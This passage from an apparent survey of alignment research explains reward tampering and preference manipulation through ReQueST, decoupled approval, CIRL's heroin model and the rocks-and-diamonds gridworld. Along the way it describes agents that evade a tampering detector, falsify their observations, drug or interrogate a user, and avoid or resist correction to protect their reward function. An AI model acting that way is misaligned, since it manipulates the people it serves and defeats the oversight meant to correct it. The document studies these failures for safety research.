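The search for wordings also affects which plan wins. Take Alice's house again, where a plain question gives keeping it an approval of 0.6 and selling it 0.3. She has lived there for years, so suppose that rewording the question barely changes what she thinks of keeping it, with a standard deviation of 0.02. She has hardly thought about selling, so there the standard deviation is 0.1. If the effects follow a normal distribution and the agent keeps the best result for each plan, the expected scores are:

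| Wordings tried for each plan | Best score for keeping | Best score for selling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| 1,000 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| 100,000 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

The agent starts to favour selling somewhere between 1,000 and 10,000 wordings, even though Alice's average answer across all wordings is still 0.6 for keeping and 0.3 for selling. If both plans were equally sensitive to wording, their best scores would rise together and the agent would keep the house. So a long search favours whichever plan the modelled person is least settled about. These figures are invented, and a real distribution might have thinner or fatter tails. But in the framing experiments described earlier, simulated people reacted more strongly than real ones, which suggests that a simulated Alice could be more pliable than in this example.

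If the agent had to average over a list of wordings it could not alter, it would gain nothing by searching for a favourable one. But someone else would have to write the list, which brings back the difficulty of specifying things in advance.

### ReQueST: choosing questions for what they teach

In 2019 and 2020, researchers tested two ways of changing how a system arrives at its questions, using small agents in games and simulated worlds. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced the earlier method, reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization (ReQueST), which is meant to ask a real person to judge hypothetical behaviour.

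ReQueST first learns a world model from recorded behaviour, which was mostly random in the experiments. It then uses that model to compose short hypothetical sequences of behaviour, and the user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. Four neural networks learn to predict the labels, and ReQueST uses them to compose the next sequences for the user to label. When the user is satisfied with the predictions, an agent plans its actions to maximise the predicted reward.

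To compose a query, the system searches for a sequence of behaviour τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

Here p(τ) is how likely the behaviour is according to the world model, and λ sets how much realism matters. J measures how useful the query is expected to be, and ReQueST alternates between four versions of it. One favours behaviour on which the networks disagree, and another favours behaviour unlike anything the user has already labelled. The other two favour behaviour with the highest and the lowest predicted reward.

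The system computes J before the user answers, so it gains nothing by choosing a question that will get a favourable answer. Even the search for the highest predicted reward works against rigging, because it shows the user behaviour that the networks may have overrated. In a navigation task, the networks' data included good outcomes in a goal area up and to the right of the start, and they wrongly predicted that going further in that direction would be better still. ReQueST composed queries about that region, the user labelled them neutral, and the error disappeared. An agent already maximising the predicted reward would have had a reason to leave the error uncorrected.

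The navigation task also contained a trap. Agents started far from it in training, but in the test they had to get past it to reach the goal. ReQueST learned to classify every unsafe state as unsafe without visiting any, and its agent never entered the trap. Rival methods that could ask only about behaviour they had carried out in training learned to recognise no unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST also did better at recognising handwritten digits when the training environment contained only the digits 5 to 9 and the test only 0 to 4, and on a car-racing game with no such change between training and test.

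Reddy and colleagues designed the navigation and digit tasks so that hypothetical questions would help. When test conditions matched those in training, ReQueST did no better than its rivals and sometimes did worse. The best value of λ also varied by task. In navigation, the queries had to be free to depart from what was possible under the world model, whereas in car racing the most realistic queries worked best, partly because strange ones are hard for a user to interpret. Strange queries would pose a further problem if the judge were a modelled human, because the model would probably predict people least accurately in situations unlike those in its data.

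However, the experiments provide little evidence about manipulation, because the users were programs that took their labels from the true reward function. No question could have confused or persuaded them. Reddy and colleagues also acknowledge that in long and complicated tasks, such as managing a public transit system, a user may be unable to judge the behaviour at all.

A follow-up, *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022), trained an agent in a simulated three-dimensional world using labels from people. It reported about a tenth of the unsafe behaviour typical of reinforcement learning during training. The method relied on people's ability to recognise unsafe or nearly unsafe states, and the paper left open what difficulties would arise in a real setting such as robotics.

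### Decoupled approval: judging an action other than the one taken

Ordinary reinforcement learning scores the action the agent has just taken. If that action also alters the judge, the altered score reinforces it. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, avoid this by drawing two actions independently from the agent's current policy. The agent carries out one, and the judge scores the other, called the query. The score then affects only how likely the agent is to choose the queried action in future.

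An example from the paper's appendix shows why this helps. A good action deserves an approval of 1 and a tampering action deserves 0, but tampering adds 10 to whatever score comes back. Under ordinary learning, the good action scores 1 and tampering scores 10, so the agent learns to tamper. Now suppose the agent uses decoupled approval and currently tampers with probability *q*:

expected score when the query is the good action = 1 + 10q

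expected score when the query is tampering = 0 + 10q

The good action leads by 1 whatever *q* is, because tampering adds the same bonus to both queries. Uesato and colleagues prove more generally that if tampering adds the same amount to every query's score, one of their algorithms makes the same update on average as it would with untampered approval.

Their other algorithm, based on Q-learning, also needs a correction. An agent's policy changes during training, so in periods when it often tampers, it also often draws tampering as its query. Tampering queries then coincide with inflated scores, even though the agent draws its action and its query independently at each step. The correction makes updates larger for queries that the agent rarely draws. Uesato and colleagues ran the appendix example 100 times from random starting points and counted the runs in which the agent favoured the good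 action more than 80% of the time. It did so in 98% of runs with the correction, 15% without it, and none without decoupling.

For a harder test they used REALab, a platform that Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) built for studying tampering. The agent moves around a three-dimensional simulated world collecting apples. It receives feedback through a pair of blocks that it can push, and the distance between them represents a number. Kumar and colleagues intended the blocks to stand for a person giving feedback, so moving a block corresponds to changing the person's preferences or what they report. Moving one block corrupts the feedback briefly, and moving the other corrupts it permanently.

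In the main task, small apples were worth 1 point each, and a large apple worth 10 lay behind a door that the agent had to unlock. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the feedback that the agent read ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10:

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
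| Approval of the action taken (Q-learning) | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval (Q-learning) | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken (policy gradients) | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval (policy gradients) | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards, with no blocks in between | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent trained on true rewards had nothing to gain by moving the blocks, so its 6% rate presumably comes from accidental collisions. Decoupled approval with policy gradients matched that rate.

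Most of the improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning came without decoupling, though. Approval already accounts for an action's long-term consequences, so the agents considered only the approval for their next action and had no reason to seek out chances to tamper. They tampered mainly when they came across the blocks on their way to the apples. Decoupling cut the remaining tampering by half or more. In a second task, where the judge had learned to disapprove of tampering, approval agents tampered in only 1% of episodes without decoupling, which left little for decoupling to prevent. Decoupling made more difference in 1,000 small, randomly generated problems, where the decoupled agent always reached at least 80% of the judge's own score and the ordinary approval agent did so in only 35% of cases.

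The detector, a neural network that Uesato and colleagues had trained to recognise tampering, caught every instance by an agent that had not trained against it. But an agent that did train against it learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

The judge in these experiments was again a program, this time a network trained on the true rewards, and training took roughly 100 million steps. Uesato and colleagues assume that approval is accurate before any tampering. They think the assumption behind their proof is too strong for many real settings, because it fails when an action specifically raises its own score. In the appendix example, suppose tampering adds 10 only when the query is also tampering. If the agent tampers with probability q, the expected score for tampering is 10q, compared with 1 for the good action, so tampering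 scores higher once q exceeds 10%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that decoupling would still work if such actions were rare enough, but left this for future research.

Persuasion tends to change approval of a particular action. An agent that puts Alice in a good mood may raise her approval of everything, which decoupling can handle, but an agent that talks her into selling her house raises her approval of selling. Decoupling also doesn't specify how the query should describe an action. In REALab the query was one of the agent's possible movements, but a question to Alice about her house has to be put into words, and if the agent chooses them, it can still search for the wording that favours its plan.

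## The heroin example: treating values as fixed and changing the person anyway

Another way to stop an agent from talking Alice into an opinion is to have it assume that her values were fixed before it existed. It would then be scored by values that its actions could not change.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) sets up a learning problem of this kind. Inverse reinforcement learning means working out what someone values from how they behave. In the cooperative version (CIRL), a human and a robot play a game in which both receive the same reward. A parameter θ fixes the human's reward function and never changes, but only the human knows it. Because the reward is shared, the human has a reason to teach the robot about θ, and the robot has a reason to learn. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities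 as it watches the human act. In one of the paper's examples, the human makes two items, and then the robot makes either 50 paperclips and 50 staples or 90 of one kind. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple 1 − θ. If the human makes two paperclips, the robot infers that θ is probably high and makes 90 more. A human with a θ of 0.52 does better to make one of each, so that the robot makes 50 of each, which is worth 50 to the human, while 90 paperclips are worth only 46.8.

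This seems to remove any reason to change the person. In CIRL, the human's answer only reveals a reward function that already exists, whereas a parent's answer created one in the example of the child and its parents, so learning in CIRL is uninfluenceable. If Alice dislikes heroin, drugging her does not change θ and lowers the robot's score.

Armstrong (2016), in *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*, argued that the protection fails because an agent that assumed people were perfectly rational could force someone to confirm, in words or actions, whichever reward function was easiest to maximise. In the comments, the alignment researcher Jessica Taylor replied with an example. Suppose an AI thinks there is a 40% chance that a person likes heroin, making a dose worth 5 to them, and a 60% chance that they dislike it, making a dose worth −5. It also assumes that people report their tastes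 correctly 80% of the time, even just after being drugged. The AI doesn't give the drug, because doing so has an expected value of −1 and the AI expects to learn the same amount either way. If it had already drugged the person, it would believe their request for more, but it does not foresee that request.

Christiano argued more generally that an AI that takes a manipulated answer at face value must have overlooked its own influence on the answer, so it has no reason to exert that influence. He wrote that he could not construct any Bayesian agent (one that updates its beliefs by the rules of probability) that behaved as Armstrong described. He allowed exceptions for designs where preferences depended on the AI's actions, or where the designers directly dictated what the AI should conclude from each observation.

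### Armstrong's model

Armstrong's post *Heroin model* describes an agent that predicts its influence on a person exactly but still misinterprets the result. The agent can force heroin on the person, again called Alice, or leave her alone. Afterwards she may strongly seek heroin, seek it, be indifferent to it, avoid it or strongly avoid it. Her behaviour has a negligible effect on the agent's score and matters only as evidence of her values. She will strongly seek more heroin if the agent forces it on her, and mildly avoid heroin if the agent leaves her alone.

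U(x, y) is the hypothesis that Alice wants heroin to degree x if the agent has forced it on her and to degree y if it has not. Each degree is an integer from −2 (strong dislike) to 2 (strong liking). Under U(x, y), forcing the drug on her scores x and leaving her alone scores −y. In 20 of the 25 hypotheses, her taste depends on what the agent does.

The agent begins with sensible beliefs. It assigns a probability of 0.45 to U(−1, −1) (a mild dislike of heroin whatever happens), 0.45 to U(−2, −2) (a strong dislike whatever happens), and 0.1 to all other hypotheses combined. Even if all of that 0.1 went to the hypothesis most favourable to heroin, forcing heroin on her would score −1.15 and leaving her alone would score 1.15.

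The agent also assumes that Alice is rational, so that what she does always matches what she wants at the time. It then learns how she would react to each of its options. It doesn't have to drug anyone to find out, since it could consult an accurate model of her in both situations. If the spare 0.1 is spread evenly over the other 23 hypotheses, the scores are:

| What the agent knows about Alice | Hypotheses that fit | Score for forcing heroin | Score for leaving her alone |
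|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond its initial beliefs | All 25 | −1.34 | 1.34 |
| She mildly avoids heroin if it leaves her alone | The five with y = −1 | −0.95 | 1.00 |
| She strongly seeks heroin if it forces it on her | The five with x = 2 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| Both reactions | U(2, −1) only | 2.00 | 1.00 |

Once the agent knows both reactions, it concludes that Alice has always had a conditional preference: she strongly likes heroin if someone forces it on her and mildly dislikes it otherwise. It forces the drug on her because satisfying the strong liking scores 2 and satisfying the mild dislike scores 1.

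The agent reaches its conclusion about Alice's values before it acts and would reach the same one whatever it did, so it isn't rigging what it learns. It also avoids Christiano's dilemma, because it knows that heroin will make Alice seek more of it but interprets this as an expression of values she had all along.

The agent's mistake is to assume that Alice is rational. Heroin makes people seek heroin regardless of what they valued before, so what Alice does after the agent has forced it on her is not evidence about her values. An agent that understood this would learn about her values only from her mild avoidance of the drug. As in the table's second row, it would leave her alone.

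More observation doesn't correct the mistake, because any behaviour is rational under some complicated enough reward function. Armstrong points out that the agent behaves worse as its predictions improve. It was harmless when it knew nothing about Alice's reactions and became dangerous when it could predict them perfectly.

### What her behaviour leaves open

A commenter on *Heroin model* found a gap in the argument. Alice never chooses whether the agent drugs her. If we subtracted 1,000 from the value of everything that happens to her after the agent forces heroin on her, she would still seek the drug just as hard. Her behaviour therefore fits both versions of her values equally well, but forcing the drug scores −998 in the new version instead of 2. Her actions show what she wants in each situation, but not which situation she would rather be in. Forcing the drug scores higher in Armstrong's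 model only because he put both situations on one scale, where strongly seeking heroin counts for more than mildly avoiding it.

Armstrong agreed that utility functions need some kind of normalisation before anyone compares them. He said he had first set up the model for an agent that estimates the size of a reward from how hard the person pursues it. The commenter asked why seeking heroin strongly should mean that having it is very good, rather than that going without it is very bad. Armstrong conceded that this was a good point. Another reader imagined a drug that does nothing except cure its own terrible withdrawal symptoms. An addict would go to great lengths to get it, but nobody gains by taking it the first time.

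The commenter also suggested how an agent could compare the two situations. Suppose forcing heroin on Alice always goes together with some event X that she can affect. If she tries to bring X about, she prefers the situation with the drug, and if she tries to prevent X, she prefers the situation without it. If she does neither, the agent should treat the situations as equally good, so it has no incentive to cause X.

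That works well for heroin, since people try hard to avoid addiction, but less well for changes they don't see coming. If a year of conversations with the agent would shift Alice's politics, she may take no precautions because she doesn't know it would happen. The agent would then count her old and new politics as equally good, and a small saving in effort could make it choose the conversations that change her.

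The two also disagreed about whether to call this manipulation. To the commenter, "making preferences easier to satisfy" suggested an AI that makes people want something trivially true, such as that the speed of light should exceed 100 metres per second. The heroin model doesn't predict that, and the drug might even make Alice harder to satisfy, if she began demanding twice as much as the agent could supply. Armstrong thought the process would end in the trivial case. Once Alice was addicted, the agent could name any reward function, ask whether it was her true one and offer her heroin for saying yes. If it assumed she was answering rationally, it could confirm any reward function it chose. The commenter predicted that a precise version of this argument would fail too, again because the agent can't infer the constant from behaviour.

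The mathematics alone doesn't determine whether the agent has done something wrong. A reader suggested a version in which the AI gives someone a single sock instead of heroin, and the person then goes looking for another sock. The mathematical structure is the same, but nobody would object.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, make a similar observation about models that allow a person's reward function to change. In their main example, an AI can turn a man, Bob, into a conspiracy theorist. The original Bob rates the first step at −100, and the converted Bob rates each later step at 100. An AI that maximizes the sum of Bob's ratings as he gives them will convert him if there are more than two steps. That seems objectionable, but the same numbers can also describe a case where the influence seems desirable. The paper compares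 eight ways of deciding which of a person's successive selves should judge. All of them either encourage unwanted influence or are so cautious that they would have the AI do nothing in many settings. So giving up the assumption of fixed values doesn't produce an obviously better objective.

The objection refutes the strong reading of the heroin model, that an agent of this type will generally drug people to make them easier to please. Whether it does so depends on how it compares Alice's life with and without the drug, and her behaviour may not settle that comparison. For the same reason, the model still supports the weaker conclusion that declaring someone's values fixed doesn't stop an agent from changing the person. If the agent interprets altered behaviour as rational, its decision depends on a comparison that the designers may have built in without noticing.

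### Why a guarantee about data does not protect the person

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, reach a more reassuring conclusion about what they call direct learning. A direct learning agent tries to maximise the reward function that its user really intends, and treats whatever the user says or does as data about it. CIRL is one example. The paper claims that the only reason such an agent can have to influence the data is to make it more informative about the intended reward function. This holds under three assumptions:

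- The data affects the world only through what the agent does in response to it.
- The data carries information about the user's reward function, but not about how the world will behave.
- The reward does not depend on the data itself.

Under these assumptions, every causal path from the data to the reward passes through one of the agent's own later actions. Better data can help the agent choose those actions, but flattering data does not increase its reward.

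Armstrong's model can satisfy all three assumptions, and the agent still forces heroin on Alice. This doesn't contradict the claim, which concerns only the agent's reasons for influencing the data. The agent drugs Alice because it has concluded that she would prefer to be in that condition, not to get a better answer from her.

The claim also depends on the likelihood function the agent uses to judge which data are informative. This function gives the probability of each thing Alice might do for each reward function she might have. If it correctly models addicts as seeking heroin whatever their values, drugging Alice only destroys evidence, and an agent that wants informative data will leave her alone. But if it models drugged people as acting rationally, the agent will expect drugging her to reveal what she wants in that condition, so the same desire for informative data gives it a reason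 to drug her.

The agent can't learn the right likelihood function from observation alone, because it never observes the intended reward function and can't check its guesses against it. The designers have to specify one. Everitt and colleagues note that CIRL derives its likelihood function from the assumption that people are approximately rational, which doesn't hold for data the agent has tampered with. A wrong likelihood function can also make the agent dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

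The usual model of approximate rationality, Boltzmann rationality, assumes that people choose each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value, so they usually pick the better option but sometimes slip. Suppose seeking heroin is worth 1 to someone who likes it and −1 to someone who doesn't, and avoiding it is worth 0 to both. The person who likes it then seeks it 73% of the time and the other person 27% of the time. An agent that begins 90% sure that Alice dislikes heroin, then drugs her and sees her seek it five times, ends up 94% sure that she likes it. With a correct account of addiction, it would still be 90% sure that she doesn't. The Boltzmann model fails here because it allows only for random slips, while the drug pushes her towards heroin every time.

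*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) presents a faster way to solve CIRL problems that also relaxes the assumption that the human is rational. Designers still need a replacement for that assumption, and for this purpose it has to cover people the agent has already altered.

### Overriding a reward function

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an agent can't work out people's irrationality and values from data alone, however much it has. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's skill, bias and confusion. Any reward function fits any behaviour if paired with a suitable planner.

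Preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem, because among the simplest are that the person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way, and that they want to do exactly what they do. Someone who pursues a goal sensibly also behaves the same way as someone who wants the opposite and gets every decision backwards, and the two explanations are about equally complex. To choose between such explanations, an agent needs assumptions about what people want and how rational they are, which it can't get from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions.

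An appendix to the paper applies this to manipulation. Before Alice acts, the agent can leave her alone or override her with propaganda, drugs or brain surgery. If it overrides her, she behaves exactly like someone maximising a reward function Rᵃ that the agent has chosen. One explanation is that she is always rational and has a twisted reward function, which equals R if the agent leaves her alone and Rᵃ if it overrides her. Another is that her reward function is always R, and the override disconnects her actions from her values. Both explanations predict her behaviour perfectly. The twisted function corresponds to the conditional preference for heroin in Armstrong's earlier model.

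Armstrong and Mindermann say that an action overrides Alice's reward function R if it puts her in a situation where her behaviour has high regret under R. Regret is the difference between the best result she could have achieved under R and the result she gets. This definition matches the intuition that something has gone wrong when she spends her life pursuing heroin. But only someone who already knows which R is hers can apply it. It also has no natural zero, so if Alice is a little irrational to begin with, an agent that fails to make her perfectly rational counts as overriding her too.

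Overriding can be attractive even to an agent that thinks the twisted function very unlikely. Let ε be the probability it gives to that function, and L the regret that the override would cause by the standard of R. Suppose that Alice is rational when left alone, and write V(R) and V(Rᵃ) for the best achievable scores under each function. Leaving her alone gives V(R), so overriding her has the higher expected score if

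ε (V(Rᵃ) − V(R)) > (1 − ε) L

For example, suppose her life would score 10 under R if the agent left her alone, and the agent can choose an Rᵃ so easy to satisfy that her life would score 100 under it. If ε is 1%, the agent gains by overriding her whenever this lowers her score under R, her real values, by less than about 0.91 points. The agent therefore has an incentive to look for an Rᵃ that is easy to satisfy and does little damage under R.

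The commenter's objection to the heroin model applies here too. The appendix considers only two reward functions, but Alice's behaviour after the override would fit equally well with others that place much less value on her being overridden. An agent that gave those other reward functions enough weight would expect no gain from the override.

A further argument in the appendix applies even when the agent knows for certain that Alice's reward function is R. Suppose she pursues R imperfectly and will score 7 when she could score 10. The agent can gain 3 points by overriding her so that she pursues R perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a robot that best served human preferences would take control away from an irrational human. They acknowledge that their formalism doesn't capture ideas such as mental integrity or self-determination. If running her own life were worth more than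 3 points to Alice and R included this, the agent would leave her alone, but the designers could not rely on R including it.

### Coercion for the sake of information

An agent with a correct likelihood function would still want information. Everitt and colleagues accept that this is often desirable, since the agent will try to find out what its task is, but they give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates its user to learn more about their preferences. Uninfluenceable learning doesn't rule this out, because it stops an agent from steering towards a particular conclusion but not from using unpleasant means to reach the right one sooner.

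Suppose an agent is 60% sure that Alice wants to keep her house. Following her real wish is worth 100 to her, and going against it is worth nothing. If the agent decides now, the expected value is 60, whereas if it knew her wish for certain, it would be 100. Suppose also that she would rather not discuss the matter, but that a night of interrogation, with a value of −15 by her own values, would get the truth out of her. Interrogating her would then have an expected value of 85, which is 25 more than deciding now, even if the agent understands her correctly and knows how much she would hate it.

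An AI that understands how people behave under pressure has no reason to use some methods on Alice. In the discussion of his first post, Armstrong imagined someone threatening a person with a gun and asking them to report that they are maximally happy. An agent with a sensible model of people would treat the report as a lie, whereas an agent that modelled people as always rational would conclude that the person loves being threatened. The first agent would have no use for such threats, because the answers would be worthless. It could still have reason to watch Alice day and night, or to keep her awake until she explained herself, if those methods produced true answers.

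Questioning a modelled Alice would spare the real Alice some of this. But the modelled Alice's answers contain only what the agent's data about the real Alice already implies. Where the model's predictions of the real Alice's answers are uncertain, the agent still has a reason to get more information from her.

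## The rocks-and-diamonds gridworld: reward tampering and scoring by the present reward function

Most reinforcement learning agents have an implemented reward function, a program that takes in information about the world and returns a number, and that the agent could rewrite. An agent that consults a modelled human has one too, because the model is software and its answers supply the score. A direct learning agent, such as the robot in CIRL, has no reward program to rewrite.

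In an analysis of reward tampering published in 2019 and revised in 2021, Everitt and colleagues work out when an agent can gain by interfering with this program, and describe designs under which it can't. One of their examples is a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves. A capable agent could use it to set its own score. In another example, rats with an electrode in the brain's pleasure centre kept pressing the button that stimulated it and forgot to eat and sleep.

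An agent can tamper with the reward function or falsify the information that goes into it. A self-driving car tampers with the input if it exploits a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to have arrived, and stops driving. With a modelled human, function tampering means editing the person, and input tampering means misleading the person about the plan.

### Causal influence diagrams

A causal influence diagram is the exact form of the incentive check described in the opening section. Squares represent the agent's decisions, diamonds its rewards, and circles everything else that matters. A solid arrow from X to Y means X can affect Y, and a dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides.

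Influencing X can be an instrumental goal only if X lies on a directed path from one of the agent's decisions to one of its rewards, meaning a path that follows the arrows all the way. For an agent that consults a modelled Alice about her house, two paths matter:

plan → what happens to the house → approval

plan → state of the modelled Alice → approval

The designers want the agent to raise the modelled human's approval only through what happens to the house, but there is also a directed path from the plan through her state to her approval. If the agent had no way to reach the model, there would be no arrow from the plan to her state, and the agent would have no reason to edit her.

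A diagram can prove that an incentive is absent but not that it is present, because an arrow shows only that one thing can affect another. For example, if the modelled Alice already gives everything top approval, the agent gains nothing by editing her, even though the diagram still contains a path for doing so. The proof also depends on the diagram being complete. If designers overlook a route from the agent to the model, they will wrongly conclude that the agent has no reason to use it.

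### The gridworld

Everitt and colleagues illustrate function tampering with a gridworld, a simulated world made of square tiles. The agent moves objects by walking into them. The map has one diamond, two rocks and a goal area, and the intended task is to bring diamonds to the goal area. Two numbers, the reward parameters, determine the agent's reward at each time step:

R = Θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

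The designers intend Θ_diamond to be +1 and Θ_rock to be −1, but the two values start out swapped, so the agent is rewarded for rocks. Stepping on the user tile sets both parameters to their intended values. Each parameter also has its own tile, which switches that parameter between −1 and +1 when the agent steps on it.

A standard agent maximises the total reward that it will observe, so it sets both parameters to +1 and then collects everything. This takes a single visit to the diamond parameter tile if the agent has avoided the user, or to the rock parameter tile if the user has just corrected it. If all three objects fit in the goal area, the agent then observes a reward of 3 at every step, while the intended function would give it 1 − 2 = −1.

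Each part of the gridworld has a counterpart in the consultation about Alice's house:

| Gridworld | Modelled human |
|---|---|
| Reward parameters | The modelled Alice's attitudes to keeping and selling the house |
| Parameter tiles | Any means the agent has of rewriting those attitudes |
| User tile | The real Alice, whose answers correct the model |
| Rocks and diamonds in the goal area | What actually happens to the house |
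| What the reward function observes | The description of the plan that the modelled Alice receives |

Setting both parameters to +1 corresponds to making Alice approve equally of keeping and selling the house, so the agent scores well whatever it does.

The gridworld differs from Alice's case because its user always sets the parameters correctly, whatever the agent has done beforehand. An agent could spend months persuading the real Alice to sell before asking her to correct the model. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) calls this feedback tampering, which means influencing the people who train a learned reward model. Everitt and colleagues treat it as a form of function tampering because it changes the reward function through its training.

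They also count it as tampering if the agent walks around the user to avoid correction. Their definition covers any influence that breaks the conditions under which the designers expect the implemented reward function to come to match the intended one. An agent that deliberately avoids hearing from Alice is therefore tampering, even if it never edits its model of her.

### Scoring the future by the present function

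In 2007 Jürgen Schmidhuber described agents, called Gödel machines, that could change any part of their own code, including the reward function. His safeguard was to have them evaluate simulated futures with the reward function they had when planning. Everitt and colleagues call this current reward function (current-RF) optimisation.

Write S_t for the state of the world at time t and Θ_t for the reward function in force at that time. A standard agent planning at time k maximises the expected value of

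R(S_{k+1}; Θ_{k+1}) + R(S_{k+2}; Θ_{k+2}) + …

whereas a current-RF agent maximises the expected value of

R(S_{k+1}; Θ_k) + R(S_{k+2}; Θ_k) + …

The agent can't affect Θ_k, because that function was in place before it acted. If the agent edited the modelled Alice and then sold the house, the edited Alice would give the sale 0.99, but the agent doesn't use her score. The present Alice gives 0.3 to a simulated future in which the house is gone and 0.6 to one in which she still has it, so the agent keeps the house. Similarly, the initial function in the gridworld gives 2 to a goal area containing both rocks, but only 1 if the diamond is there too. The agent therefore has no reason to adopt a function that rewards both rocks and diamonds.

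Because the present reward function can change from one step to the next, such an agent may undo its own earlier actions. If a correction arrives halfway through the task, the agent might push rocks into the goal area and later remove them to make room for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues call this time-inconsistency (TI). How the agent responds to the user depends on whether it plans for changes to its reward function.

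A TI-considering agent predicts that its later actions will follow whatever reward function it has by then. If the function will change, those actions will score badly by the present one, so the agent has reason to prevent the change. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems would generally try to preserve their goals for this reason. In the diagram, a directed path runs from the agent's present action, through its next reward function and next action, to a reward that the present function assigns.

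A TI-ignoring agent plans as if it will always pursue its present reward function, even though it will in fact switch to the new one after a correction. This removes the directed path through the next reward function, so the agent has no incentive to change or protect that function. Stuart Armstrong and Laurent Orseau had used the same technique in 2016 to design agents that don't resist interruption.

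In the gridworld, again assuming that everything fits in the goal area, the optimal agents end up as follows:

| Agent | What it does | Final reward per step, as observed | Final reward per step, by the intended function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Sets both parameters to +1 and collects everything | 3 | −1 |
| TI-considering | Avoids the user and the parameter tiles, and collects the rocks | 2 | −2 |
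| TI-ignoring | Passes the user and collects the diamond | 1 | 1 |

The TI-considering agent scores lowest on the intended reward function, although it never touches a parameter tile. Current-RF optimisation removes its reason to rewrite its own reward function, but also leads it to protect that function when it is a bad one.

Suppose that the agent's model of Alice wrongly scores selling the house at 0.8, and scores keeping it at 0.6. If the agent asks the real Alice, she will correct the score for selling to 0.3, and the agent will keep the house. A TI-considering agent foresees that, by its present model, this conversation would reduce its score from 0.8 to 0.6, so it would give up as much as 0.2 to avoid her. A TI-ignoring agent assumes that it will sell the house whatever she tells it, so it expects 0.8 either way. It has no reason to avoid her, but it won't ask her if doing so would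 lower its score by even 0.01.

The TI-ignoring agent in the gridworld meets the user only because of the map's layout. It starts next to a wall with the user tile directly below it, and the shortest route to the objects runs over that tile. If the user stood in a far corner, the agent would have no reason to go there, whereas a direct learning agent that trusted the user would go there first. Another drawback of this indifference is that the agent wouldn't avoid a parameter tile that happened to lie on its shortest route. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises a similar result from 2016 by Everitt, Filan, Daswani and Hutter, in which an agent they call ignorant may modify itself through indifference.

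A TI-ignoring agent also has no reason to keep its options open. It might sign the contract for Alice's house an hour before she is due to correct the model. To address this, Everitt and colleagues suggest that an agent could learn its user's values, either by direct learning or by working out what the user would have said without its influence, and ignore only future changes to the learning process itself. It could then prepare for several possible conclusions about what Alice wants, and would not resist if someone replaced a learning process that had gone wrong.

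Designers may build either type of agent by accident. Theoretical work that Everitt and colleagues cite suggests that some variants of SARSA, an algorithm that learns from the actions an agent goes on to take, may naturally consider later changes. Q-learning, which assumes the best available action at the next step, may naturally ignore them. One advantage of a TI-considering agent is that it will also protect a good reward function from accidental damage. For a modelled human, this protection is useful only once the model is accurate enough that nobody needs to correct it.

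### Where the assumptions can fail

Current-RF optimisation removes the incentive to alter the reward function only if nothing else makes altering it worthwhile. Everitt and colleagues state three assumptions, which they say would be easy to miss without the diagrams.

The reward function must be private, so that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. This condition fails if other people or machines can inspect the function. Everitt and colleagues mention an agent that changes its reward function to convince others that it is inclined to cooperate. In Alice's case, a buyer might inspect the agent's model of her to find the lowest price she would accept. The agent would then have a reason to make the modelled Alice more stubborn than the real one, even if the present Alice judged the result.

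The function must also be state-based, meaning that the score for a future moment depends on the state of the world then, and not on which reward function the agent has by then. A simple count of diamonds satisfies this, but a model of a person may not, because people care about what others think of them and how machines represent them. If the modelled Alice wanted the AI to represent her as generous, the agent could please her by editing its model of her. If she disliked anyone altering the model, even a TI-ignoring agent would have a reason to block corrections.

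The remaining assumption, which applies only to TI-considering agents, is that the reward function carries no information about how the world will behave. Otherwise, an agent might change the function to see how the user reacts, because the reaction could reveal something useful. For example, it might make the modelled Alice keen on selling the house and watch how quickly the real Alice objected, to find out whether she had plans for it. A TI-ignoring agent assumes that it will never observe its later reward functions, so it expects to learn nothing this way.

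Even if all three assumptions hold, the present reward function may be a poor guide to what people want. Everitt and colleagues leave specifying a good one to others.

### False pictures and belief-based rewards

A second gridworld shows input tampering. The agent and its reward function get the same view of only four tiles, up and to the right of the agent, and the reward depends on how many diamonds appear in the goal area. The agent can add a fake diamond to its view by visiting a special tile. Everitt and colleagues compare the fakes to pictures taped to a camera lens, because they follow the agent as it moves. The agent gets the highest observed reward by filling its view with fake diamonds and walking to the goal area. Current-RF optimisation doesn't prevent this, since the present reward function would also count the fakes.

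If an agent and its reward function use the same observations, the agent has some reason to keep them accurate, because it needs them to navigate. The incentive to tamper is stronger when the two have separate sources of information, as an agent and a modelled human usually do. The agent plans with everything it knows, while the modelled Alice sees only the description that the agent gives her.

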